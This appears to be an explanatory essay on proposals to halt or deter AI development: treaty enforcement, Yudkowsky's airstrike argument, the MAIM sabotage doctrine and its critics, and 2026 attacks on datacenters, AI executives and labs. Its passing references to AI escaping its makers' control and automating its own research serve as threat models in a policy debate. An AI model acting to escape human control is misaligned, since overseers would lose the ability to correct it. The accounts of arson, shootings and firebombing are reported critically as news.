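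Members would make violations a crime under their own laws. A country that refused to join could lose access to chips and face sanctions. As a last resort, it could face sabotage or military force. Barnett and Scher compare this scenario with three others. In the last column, "harmful lock-in" means bad values or a bad regime become permanent.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
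|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project: the US government races for control of global AI development | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch: companies carry on much as they do today | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage: rival countries deter one another | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher, who already favour a halt, based these ratings on their own judgment and rated a halt that works. They concede that it would be difficult to put in place. The risk of war would not be low if a treaty collapsed halfway, or if its members enforced it against an unwilling nuclear power. Someone who thinks a treaty is unlikely to succeed could accept every rating in the table and still work towards one of the other scenarios.

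### Would China stop?

The most common objection is that if the United States stopped, China would carry on and build the most powerful AI first. Earlier in 2026, Amodei argued that authoritarian countries would keep going because AI has enormous economic and military value and nobody could enforce an agreement. He still cites this danger as a reason to reject a full pause.

The objection is weak against a short delay. Amodei puts the US lead over Chinese models at six to twelve months, so a six-week pause by every US developer would use up between 12 and 23 percent of it. The objection is much stronger against the longer delay he hopes for. He writes that an extra year or two before AI becomes critically powerful would greatly reduce the risk, but a delay that long would use up the whole US lead unless China also slowed down or US policy lengthened the lead.

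Amodei therefore wants to combine the slowdown with limits on trade. The United States would restrict sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. It would also protect its models better against theft and unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In January he said China was several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity (SiliconANGLE, 2026). If that is right, chip limits could preserve the American lead for longer than the six-to-twelve-month gap between models suggests. He supports three bills for this purpose. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require technology for checking where exported chips are, which inspectors could also use to enforce a halt.

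However, the trade limits may make an agreement harder to reach. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, attacked Amodei's plan as an attempt to exclude China and preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". Fist and colleagues argue that a longer US lead would give Washington more leverage in negotiations, but it would do so only if Washington were willing to relax some limits in return for cooperation. If China expected the limits to continue whatever it did, it would gain much less by agreeing to slow down.

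*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions whether racing is in either country's interest. In the usual argument for racing, AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. The table shows how good each outcome is for one country. The first two columns of numbers come from the paper's version of the dilemma, and the last is an example of how the numbers could change if racing greatly increased the risk of catastrophe. Only the order of the numbers matters.

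| The rival's choice | Hold back | Race, if racing adds little danger | Race, if racing adds great danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Races | 0 | 2 | 1 |

If racing adds little danger, it is the better choice in both rows. If it adds great danger, a country should hold back as long as it expects its rival to do so, because 3 is better than 2. It should still race against a rival that is certain to race, because 1 is better than 0. Inspections would then be very valuable, because the countries would need a way to reassure each other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that each country influences what the other expects, so a government that races because it assumes its rival will race may cause its rival to do so.

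This argument won't persuade a government that thinks the danger is small. President Trump rejected the slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", although the United States and China agreed that month to set up a hotline for AI incidents. The objection about China is not enough reason to reject a treaty that includes China, as long as inspectors could catch cheating. thezvi, who thinks the US lead is large enough to make the worry about China manageable, wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. Amodei's other reasons, that AI will bring great benefits and that developers can build it safely, would still apply in that case.

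### Better algorithms and stored-up chips

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation, so a fixed compute threshold becomes less effective each year. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take less than 10^24 in seven years, and developers could train it without breaking the treaty.

A halt would slow this process, because researchers often need large experiments to find out which methods work, and the ban on research is meant to slow it further. The coalition could also lower the limit on compute. But if the limit fell to 10^22 operations, the 16 chips that needed four years to exceed the old limit could exceed the new one in about two weeks. Inspectors would then have to track much smaller groups of chips, including those in many universities and ordinary businesses. A halt based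 on compute could delay AI development by years, but it would become more intrusive the longer it lasted. A pause of a few weeks would largely avoid this problem, because the algorithms would have little time to improve.

A pause could also end with a jump in the size of training runs if factories kept making chips while nobody trained larger models. Suppose the world's supply of AI chips doubles every year. After a three-year halt, a developer with the same share of the supply could start a training run on eight times as many chips. After a six-week halt, it would have only about 8 percent more.

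The jump would not normally bring powerful AI sooner than if nobody had paused, since developers would have used those chips anyway. The danger is more sudden progress. Without a pause, developers might notice a problem in a model twice as large as its predecessor and fix it before they built one eight times as large. To avoid a sudden jump, the coalition could limit chip production during the halt, or raise the training threshold in small steps at the end. Both measures would require inspections to continue, and neither would be possible if the halt ended because the coalition had collapsed.

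### Power, lives and wealth

The body that enforced a halt would know where nearly all the world's advanced chips were and could decide who used them. A government that controlled this body could cripple a rival's AI industry or exempt its own secret projects. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of harmful lock-in as medium under a halt, the same as under the light-touch scenario, so by their own judgment a halt would not reduce this danger from its current level. They would have to argue that a race for global control is worse. Shared control of the inspectors, open rules and a requirement to renew the treaty regularly would help, though each renewal would also give members a chance to leave.

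When a single company pauses, no one gains authority over other developers. A coordinated slowdown could still concentrate power if the leading companies wrote the limits. This is one reason Fist and colleagues want to avoid rules that favour a small set of companies.

The objection about lives and wealth applies to any delay, but a longer delay does more harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later, and Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, some people might die because of a six-week delay, and vastly more would die because of a halt of several decades. Whether a delay is justified despite these deaths depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much the delay would reduce that risk.

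A halt would preserve some of these benefits. Hospitals and laboratories could keep using existing models, many of which they have barely begun to adopt, and scientists could still train small specialised ones. Training the protein model AlphaFold took far less computation than MIRI's limit would allow. But Amodei's forecast depends on general systems more capable than today's, which developers could not train during a halt. A halt might also slow the safety research that could allow it to end. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the view that researchers learn how to make advanced AI safe mainly by studying and using more advanced AI. If that is mostly true, a short pause would let researchers catch up with existing models, but after some years they would have less and less to learn from them.

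## Why do some argue that states should be ready to attack datacenters?

An international halt to AI development could fail if one country refused to join and trained more powerful AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that other governments should then be willing to destroy that country's datacenter as a last resort. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) expect rival powers to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects with or without a treaty, and they want to make threats of sabotage predictable enough to prevent a war.

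Either kind of attack could start a war, so supporters have to show both that AI is dangerous and that an attack, or the threat of one, would leave people safer.

### Yudkowsky's article in TIME

TIME published Yudkowsky's article in March 2023, the same month the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause. He thought six months was far too short. He believes that if anyone builds AI much more intelligent than humans with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. He wrote that learning to build it safely could easily take 30 years. Scientists normally learn from failed experiments, but nobody would survive this kind of failure.

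If these premises are true, it doesn't matter who builds the AI or why, so a ban has to cover everyone. Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. If intelligence agencies found that a country that had not joined the ban was building a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, other countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

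Some readers concluded that he wanted nuclear attacks on countries that refused to sign. He answered on Twitter that he meant conventional strikes by governments. The nuclear risk he had in mind was that the target might retaliate, and he opposed using nuclear weapons first. He wanted the allies to announce in advance what they would attack, because he thinks both world wars began when countries had not made clear what would make them fight. He did not expect any government to adopt the policy.

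Yudkowsky denies that he called for violence. He argues that every law ultimately relies on force, because the police will arrest people who defy it, and that he was only being honest about what an effective treaty would require. He does not endorse unlawful attacks. The comparison with the police works fairly well for a country that accepted the treaty and then broke it. But he would also support bombing a country that never signed, and calling such a strike law enforcement doesn't make it lawful.

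### What international law allows

A treaty binds only the countries that join it, so a country that stayed out of an AI ban would not violate it by training a large model. The UN Charter, which binds nearly every country, forbids states from using force against each other, with two main exceptions. The UN Security Council can authorise force against a threat to international peace, and a state can defend itself against an armed attack.

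Many lawyers think self-defence also allows a state to use force against an attack that is about to happen, which they call pre-emptive force. Far fewer accept preventive force, which a state uses against a danger that may develop later. Training a model is not an armed attack, and if the fear is that the developer will lose control of the model, the developer's government may not intend to harm anyone. An airstrike on the developer's datacenter would therefore almost certainly count as preventive.

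The Security Council could make such a strike legal by declaring the training run a threat to peace. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto its decisions, so it could never authorise force against one of them.

Yudkowsky concedes that most international agreements bind only their members and that his proposal is extraordinary. He cites one precedent, the 1981 Israeli airstrike that destroyed an unfinished nuclear reactor at Osirak in Iraq. He thinks that without the strike, Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait nine years later.

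Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor is a poor legal precedent, because no treaty had authorised it and the Security Council unanimously condemned it as a clear violation of the UN Charter. The raid is better evidence that a country can destroy a dangerous facility without starting a major war, as Israel did again in Syria in 2007. However, neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons, and Yudkowsky's policy would also apply to countries that do. Some historians think the Osirak raid pushed Iraq into a larger, secret weapons programme, in which case it may not have delayed an Iraqi bomb at all.

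The law could change if most governments came to see large training runs as a deadly threat. The history of nuclear weapons suggests it would change slowly. Governments have feared the spread of these weapons for decades but have never signed a treaty that lets its members bomb any outsider who builds a suspicious reactor.

### Threatening a nuclear power

If China told the United States to shut OpenAI's datacenters within six months or face airstrikes, Washington would almost certainly refuse. It might think China was bluffing, and it would worry that giving in would invite further demands. It might also hide its datacenters and speed up its research in the hope of building better defences. When the six months ended, China would have to back down or attack a nuclear power, and the danger from AI would be no lower than before.

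A broad coalition would have a better chance than China alone, particularly if its own members obeyed the same limit. Yudkowsky insists that they do, and he wants the United States to show China that it is not seeking an advantage. But a nuclear-armed country that still refused to join would be in much the same position as the United States in the example. Yudkowsky argues that if the allies truly believed a datacenter could kill everyone, they would attack it whatever the owner threatened, so the safest course is to make that clear early. That may help if the owner believes them, but a government that thinks the danger is imaginary may doubt that anyone would risk nuclear war over a datacenter.

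States that agreed on such a treaty could also try sanctions, chip limits and heavy spending on safety research before a strike. The better these measures worked, the less a strike would add.

### How much would a strike have to achieve?

Suppose a strike has a 5 percent chance of starting a war that kills 1 billion people. On average, the strike then kills 50 million people. Human extinction would kill all of today's 8 billion people, so lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average. The strike must therefore lower that chance by more than 0.625 percentage points (50 million divided by 80 million) to save more people alive today than it kills, on average.

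The table shows how this break-even point changes under different assumptions.

| Chance of war | Deaths in the war | Expected deaths | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 billion | 10 million | 0.125 points |
| 5% | 1 billion | 50 million | 0.625 points |
| 5% | 5 billion | 250 million | 3.125 points |
| 20% | 1 billion | 200 million | 2.5 points |
| 40% (ten strikes at 5% each) | 1 billion | 400 million | 5 points |

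People who agree about the chance of war can still disagree about whether a strike is justified, because they start from different estimates of the risk of extinction. If a strike has to lower that risk by 0.6 percentage points to be justified, someone who puts the risk at 99 percent needs it to remove less than a hundredth of the danger, while someone who puts it at 1 percent needs a single strike to remove more than 60 percent.

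The calculation is also easy to misuse, because a strike usually reduces risk by much less than the project's total danger. Suppose intelligence agencies report a project that, if it exists, has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction. If such reports are right only half the time, the average danger is 5 percent. If the owner can rebuild, and a strike ends the project for good only a quarter of the time, the strike reduces the risk by 1.25 percentage points, which is still enough to break even. If the project's danger were 4 percent instead of 10, the strike would reduce the risk by only 0.5 points and would lead to more deaths than it prevented.

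The coalition would risk war even when its intelligence was wrong. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that did not exist, and an AI project might be easier to hide than a weapons factory, or to suspect where there is none. The figure for rebuilding is too harsh in one respect, since a delay has some value if safety researchers use it well.

Comparing a strike with doing nothing also overstates its benefit. If sanctions alone would cut the risk by 1 percentage point and a strike would cut it by 1.25, the strike adds only 0.25 points. On the other hand, if the threat of a strike persuades a country to stop, nobody is killed. A person who cares about future generations would also accept a higher risk of war, because extinction would prevent all of them from being born.

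The damage to international law is harder to quantify. If one coalition could bomb a country over a disputed forecast, other governments could cite the same reasoning to bomb a reactor or a biology laboratory. The table does not include deaths from those later attacks.

Many people would reject the strike even if it passed the test. Suppose a small country that never signed the treaty trains a large model to find a cure for a local disease. A strike might kill technicians and neighbours who have done nothing wrong, and would expose a billion others to a war they had no say in. Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that the developer is also gambling with everyone's lives without their consent, which is a serious argument if the evidence of danger is strong. But if the danger rests on a forecast that experts dispute, a government should need much more than a small expected gain before it kills people.

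### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang set out MAIM in March 2025 in a paper called *Superintelligence Strategy*. Their argument doesn't depend on near-certain extinction.

Proponents start by predicting that states will act in their own interest. Suppose the United States is close to building superintelligence. If it keeps control of the AI, it might develop weapons that make China's nuclear arsenal useless. If it loses control, the AI might destroy China along with everyone else. Either outcome threatens China's survival, so China has good reason to disrupt the project before it succeeds. The United States would have the same reason to disrupt a Chinese project. If both governments understand this, neither gains much by trying to dominate the other through AI.

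The sabotage would begin with covert steps, which would warn the rival and give it a chance to back down. It would escalate only if the rival carried on, first to physical strikes on AI facilities and then to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

They also propose measures to keep these threats from escalating. Governments would discuss which projects they consider intolerable and learn to tell them apart from ordinary AI services. Governments would also build datacenters away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would avoid protecting their projects so heavily that a rival felt forced to act early, and would eventually let inspectors check what each side was doing.

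Wildeford and Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that it can be hard to tell whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. The difference matters because rival powers might sabotage each other's AI even if doing so is unwise. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) present MAIM as both in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that the motive for sabotage will exist whatever anyone recommends, and that the proposed measures would make it less dangerous.

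Barnett and Scher give the prediction some support. They point out that states have often sabotaged rivals' military technology, and they think their "Threat of Sabotage" scenario may come about by default. In this scenario, fear of attack leads countries to police themselves and keep AI capabilities low. They add that it would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could sabotage it.

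So far, however, governments have not behaved as predicted. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) asks why, apart from limits on exports, nobody can yet observe threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress. Mazarr, of the US research organisation RAND, suggests an answer in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He sees little sign that American or Chinese leaders expect a sudden defeat. American officials assume they can stay ahead, while Chinese experts, according to most reports, see a gradual contest in which the wide use of AI matters as much as having the best model.

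### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other would destroy it in return. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and argue that MAIM lacks or may lack them. The table covers five of these, with Hendrycks and Khoja's answers.

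| | Nuclear deterrence | Objection to MAIM | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger | A nuclear launch | AI advances gradually, with no obvious line to cross | Fully automated AI research is a usable line, and talks can refine it |
| Warning | Each side can see missiles coming | A rival may hide its project or misread the other's | Espionage works now, and inspections could follow |
| Identifying the attacker | Usually clear | AI could disguise who is responsible | Fear of sabotage deters a project whoever carries it out |
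| Reliability | Retaliation would almost certainly be devastating | The project may survive or move elsewhere | Delay and expense still discourage a race |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know the rules | Few governments think in these terms | Attitudes will change as officials grasp the danger |

Hendrycks and Khoja say the comparison is misleading because MAIM relies on prevention, like US efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, rather than retaliation. This is a good answer to the point about identifying an attacker, but Mazarr thinks prevention makes MAIM less stable. During the Cold War, each side knew it could still retaliate after an attack, so neither had to hurry. Under MAIM, a government that waits for better evidence may find that its rival's AI can already block the sabotage, so it has a reason to act while it is still unsure.

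### Hidden projects and unclear red lines

Jason Ross Arnold explains in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a government can misjudge a rival's AI in two ways. The United States might see China stockpiling chips and attack what turns out to be a national cloud computing service. Or it might count the chips correctly but miss a new algorithm that makes far better use of them. DeepSeek's low-cost model surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025.

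Arnold fears that this uncertainty could reinforce itself. If the United States suspects that China is about to attack, it has a reason to attack first, and China, knowing this, has a reason to attack even sooner. Spying may not calm either side, because spies who check a rival's progress can also steal its methods.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at "intelligence recursion", meaning AI systems doing research on better AI without human help. But companies approach this point in small steps, and Amodei thinks they have already taken the first. A rival state would have to decide whether to act when AI did half, nine-tenths or all of the research, and each step would look too small to justify a war.

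Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can work without specifying exactly what would trigger it. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. This shows that deterrence can work despite some vagueness. But everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas the automation of research happens inside a company, where even the managers may disagree about how far it has gone.

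The problem is worse if AI advances quickly. Some researchers think that full automation could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, which would leave rivals almost no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most forecasts allow months or years. MIRI thinks the line comes too late in either case and would prefer to draw it at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in datacenters, which are easier to observe from abroad. But an earlier line would forbid much more ordinary AI development. That matters less to MIRI, which already wants a halt, than to people who support MAIM as a way to keep building AI.

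Inspections would help with all of this, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that the threat of sabotage could persuade a rival to accept them. MIRI finds the reasoning circular. A government needs inspections to know when a rival has crossed the line, but under MAIM it gets them by threatening to punish a crossing that it can't yet detect. It could threaten something else, such as unrelated industries, but that would look much more like blackmail. Rivals might also agree to inspections because both sides fear mistakes, as happened in nuclear arms control, but then the agreement would result more from fear of war than from any particular threat.

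### Delay or prevention?

Sabotage may only slow a determined country down. Engineers can usually restore a damaged model from a saved version, and a government can replace a destroyed building. MIRI's critique describes exercises in which participants played the United States and China. The two sides often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both without stopping either. The sample was small, as the critique's author acknowledges, and players in a game risk far less than real governments do.

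Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a related problem in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. A country that gives up its project under threat loses roughly what it would lose if a rival destroyed the project. Suppose it thinks it has a 20 percent chance of finishing before anyone can stop it, and no chance if it gives up. The threat then gives it little reason to give up unless an attack would do it further harm.

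The attacker could impose that extra penalty by threatening targets outside AI. MIRI points out that this would turn deterrence by denial, which makes a project likely to fail, into deterrence by punishment, which makes the country regret trying. Punishment is usually more likely to escalate.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. A country that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. It may choose safer methods if rivals threaten only the most dangerous ones. And if it ignores every warning, other governments will know that its intentions are hostile. These would be real benefits, but they would only slow and steer a race, which is less than the word "assured" implies.

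### Would the threats make war more likely?

According to Mazarr, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. If he is right, a threat to stop a rival's whole AI effort by conventional force isn't credible. A limited attack might be possible but could still set off a much larger conflict. Wildeford and Delaney note that US nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and Washington might guess this and continue developing AI.

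Rehman and his colleagues warned that constant suspicion could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could lead to war, but they blame the race to superintelligence and say that MAIM would reduce the danger. They are right that governments could attack AI projects even without a doctrine that calls for it. But a public doctrine could make sabotage seem normal, and officials who have prepared an attack and announced the conditions for it may find it embarrassing to hold back.

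The critics and defenders also disagree about who the aggressor would be. Rehman and colleagues call the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this description fits the country seeking total dominance, and that its rivals would be defending themselves. But each government would decide this for itself, and a country that says it wants AI to cure diseases and make its people richer would see an attack on its datacenters as unprovoked. The Charter's limits on preventive force would support that view unless an attack by that country was imminent.

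MAIM works only if AI projects stay vulnerable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if governments made their projects very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. MAIM is therefore in some tension with the demand for better security at AI companies, because measures that stop criminals from stealing a dangerous model can also keep out a foreign government that wants to disrupt it.

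Some of MAIM's critics at RAND would accept that consequence and protect AI systems as well as possible. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other closely, keep up with its progress, and prepare its own infrastructure and population for AI-related attacks and accidents. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also make resilience the priority in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, rather than trying to win the race or slow it down.

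Mazarr's plan depends on his belief that powerful AI will arrive gradually and unevenly, better at some tasks than others, so that no country suddenly gains complete dominance. If he is right, countries will have less reason to attack and more time to adapt. Resilience would be much less useful against a sudden leap to superintelligence, especially if the AI escaped its makers' control. A rival would have the strongest motive to sabotage such a leap, but also the least warning of it. MAIM would be most likely to work if AI advanced fast enough to frighten governments but slowly enough for them to see what was happening.

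### Datacenters attacked in war

States have already attacked datacenters. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Amazon confirmed both direct strikes, Fortune (2026) reported. An article from Georgia Tech calls this the first time a country deliberately targeted commercial datacenters in wartime.

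Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain attack was meant to identify how such centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. The US military runs some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence tasks, according to Fortune (2026). Nobody outside the companies and governments involved knows whether the attacks affected that work. The stated reason is also odd, because Bahrain is the site where it is least clear that Iran's hit was deliberate.

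In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit three datacenters belonging to Yandex, a Russian internet company. This was retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukraine's datacenters, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Ukraine later struck another being built for Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. Hall (2026), in *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets*, describes the attacks in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine as a new front in war.

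None of these governments said it attacked to prevent superintelligence. The countries involved were already at war or close to it, so we can infer little from the attacks about what would happen if one great power struck another's datacenter in peacetime. But the attacks do weaken one of Wildeford and Delaney's objections, that governments regard missile attacks on datacenters as unacceptable.

They also offer some evidence about rebuilding. In September AWS said it could not restore data stored only at two of the damaged sites, but that most customers had resumed work in other regions, according to Mint's *Decoded*. A bank can move its website to another datacenter much more easily than a developer can replace a frontier training cluster. Russia may take longer to recover, because the Yandex sites held supercomputers with American chips that it now struggles to buy, but Mint considers the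 long-term effect on the country's AI uncertain.

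## Who has attacked AI companies and infrastructure, and why?

In 2026, attackers burned power cables in Berlin, targeted two American homes, vandalised an AI institute in Montreal and broke into a datacenter site in Amsterdam. Only one of the five attacks has a known link to the fear that AI will wipe out humanity. The known motives for the others include concerns about energy, war, wealth and a plan to build a datacenter nearby.

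### The Berlin power cut

On 3 January arsonists destroyed cables connected to a power station in south-west Berlin. About 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses lost electricity, most of them until 7 January, according to Computer Weekly's *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack on key energy infrastructure* (2026). The blackout was reportedly the city's longest since the Second World War, and it left more than 100,000 people without heating in freezing weather.

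The Volcano Group, a far-left network that has claimed acts of sabotage since 2011, took responsibility for the attack. It said its targets were the fossil fuel economy and "energy-guzzling" technologies such as AI. Much of the harm fell on households, and the group apologised to poorer residents but had little sympathy for the owners of villas in the area. A few days later it wrote that it would have acted at a warmer time of year if it had known the full consequences.

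German federal prosecutors opened a terrorism investigation and offered €1 million for information. The offer expired in February, and by mid-July investigators had announced no success (Koch-Klaucke, *Halbes Jahr nach Stromausfall in Berlin*, 2026). Days later, a newspaper reported that federal police had identified suspects, but no details about them were public (Mandurino, *Tatverdächtige identifiziert*, 2026).

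The attack was one of several on Berlin's power supply. Four people are under investigation for a fire in September 2025 that cut power to a technology park and about 50,000 homes. They have gone to court to stop investigators from using their seized phones, and a year after the fire no judge had ruled on this, according to dpa-AFX's *Anschlag auf Strom in Adlershof* (2026). In October a group calling itself "Children of Wrath" claimed responsibility for another cable fire. It wanted to cut power to companies whose products have both civil and military uses, according to Berliner Morgenpost's *Starkstromkabel in Marzahn in Brand gesetzt*.

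### Two attacks on homes

Early on 6 April, someone fired about 13 shots into the house of Indianapolis councilman Ron Gibson while he and his eight-year-old son were inside. Nobody was hurt. A note at the door read "No data centers". Gibson had just backed a $500 million datacenter in Martindale-Brightwood, a historically Black neighbourhood in his district. Residents had protested for months, partly because earlier industry had polluted the area, according to Wu's *Shots fired at home of Indiana politician*.

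Police called the shooting "isolated" and "targeted" but did not describe a suspect. Abrams (2026) wrote in June that the note was the only immediate sign of a motive, in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*. Gibson said disagreement was fine but it was "never okay to threaten someone with violence", according to WIBC's *Councilman Speaks After Shots Are Fired at His Home*.

Four days after the shooting, a firebomb set fire to a gate at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building. Nobody was hurt at either place. According to court filings, he had written that AI was a danger to humanity and warned of "impending extinction". Gold (2026) reported in *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home held without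 bail* that, according to police, he was carrying a document that called for the killing of AI executives and investors.

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May to the state charges, which include the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard and carry up to life in prison. He also faces federal charges over a firearm and the use of explosives, and the federal prosecutor promised to treat the case as domestic terrorism. His public defender, Diamond Ward, at first called the case "a property crime, at best". She later blamed a mental health crisis "and not any desire to harm", according to Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). Her claim bears on the attempted murder charges because they require an intent to kill.

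In June police were trying to identify a woman who might have helped the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the OpenAI CEO's San Francisco home (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). On 8 July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, where a judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*).

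### Montreal and Amsterdam

In mid-September about ten people vandalised two buildings in Montreal, one belonging to Mila, Quebec's AI research institute, and the other to an AI company. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab, Leave Graffiti* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the offices as ransacked, but the police spokesman it quotes mentions only smashed windows and graffiti. One slogan read "burn the data centers". Police questioned a 25-year-old woman and released her without conditions.

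On 6 November protesters entered the construction site of a datacenter being built for Microsoft in Amsterdam. Some climbed a crane and others clashed with police. Officers arrested 218 people, and all of them were free by the next day, according to Hart van Nederland's *Alle 218 aangehouden demonstranten bij datacentrum weer vrij* (2026). Police say the protesters forced their way in, that some damaged the site and that some had items probably stolen from it. The datacenter is filing a criminal complaint.

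Police detained the protesters on suspicion of trespassing, so the number of arrests doesn't show how many people caused damage. The break-in took place during a campaign of mostly ordinary protest. *Protesters break into Microsoft data center site in Amsterdam* (Corder and Naishadham, 2026) reports that groups in 15 European countries planned events that weekend, including a gathering of about 100 people in front of Poland's parliament. Trespassing on a building site is far less serious than shooting at a house with a child inside, and counting the two as equal examples of anti-AI violence would be misleading.

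### What the stated motives have in common

The table shows which grievances the attackers or protesters expressed. For the two attacks on homes, the grievances are taken from the note and from what the authorities say about the accused man's writings.

| Incident | Human extinction caused by AI | Energy and environment | A local building plan | Wealth and corporate power | War and surveillance |
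|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin, January | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Indianapolis, April | Not known | Not known | Probably | Not known | Not known |
| San Francisco, April | Yes, according to court filings | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Montreal, September | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Amsterdam, November | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

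When the Volcano Group wrote about extinction, it meant the loss of species through environmental destruction. In Amsterdam, Nathan Timmer of the protest group Geef Tegengas ("Push Back") said that nobody needed the datacenter and that it would serve only "AI slop", warfare and surveillance. Pro-Palestinian activists joined the protest. Microsoft has acknowledged selling cloud services and software to the Israeli military (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Activists occupy site of Microsoft data centre in Amsterdam*). These complaints are about what companies and armies do with AI now, and don't depend on AI escaping human control. The Montreal slogan names a target but gives no reason for attacking it.

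The same policy would therefore not satisfy everyone. A treaty against superintelligence could leave the Amsterdam project untouched, since people could still use existing models there. A datacenter that ran entirely on wind power would not reassure someone who expected AI to kill everyone.

Five widely reported incidents are not a representative sample, and people don't always give their real reasons. The one case linked to fear of extinction is one of two in which the attacker targeted a particular person's home. Most of these incidents had little to do with existential risk, but fear of it may have contributed to one of the most dangerous.

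### Is anti-technology extremism new?

Mauro Lubrano, who wrote the book *Stop the Machines*, says anti-technology extremism occurs in many different ideologies. Abrams gives examples from across the political spectrum. The politics of Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", were hard to classify. The far-right gunman who attacked mosques in Christchurch in 2019 drew on ecofascism, which combines environmental concerns with racism, while the Earth Liberation Front justified its attacks with left-wing environmentalism.

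The Volcano Group fits this account well because it added AI to the targets it already had. It had attacked railways, power lines and the electricity supply of a Tesla factory before it cited AI's energy use in January, and it also called for sabotage against the car and arms industries.

Abrams thinks AI is now producing a distinct worldview that can lead to violence by itself. The writings that prosecutors attribute to Moreno-Gama could be an example, but her other evidence is weaker. She includes an alleged plot to attack a UFC fight at the White House with drones. The connection to technology is that one suspect had been in contact with a religious, anti-government group whose many complaints included datacenters' use of water. She also writes that anti-technology violence is accelerating but gives no count of attacks in earlier years, so a few prominent cases close together could give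 the same impression.

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a scholar of political violence, tries to explain the anger. In Abrams's summary of his framework, AI creates grievances by changing the economy, the power of the state and other institutions, and people's social and personal lives. He thinks violence is also more likely because of an "accountability gap", meaning it is hard to say who is responsible when AI causes harm, and a "tempo problem", meaning the technology changes faster than governments can regulate it or compensate people who lose out.

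Governments can influence some of the conditions in this framework. A liability shield, for example, would widen the accountability gap by removing a lawful way for injured people to seek redress. But police can't use the framework to predict who will become violent, since millions of people share these grievances and almost none of them attack anyone.

### Do warnings of extinction invite violence?

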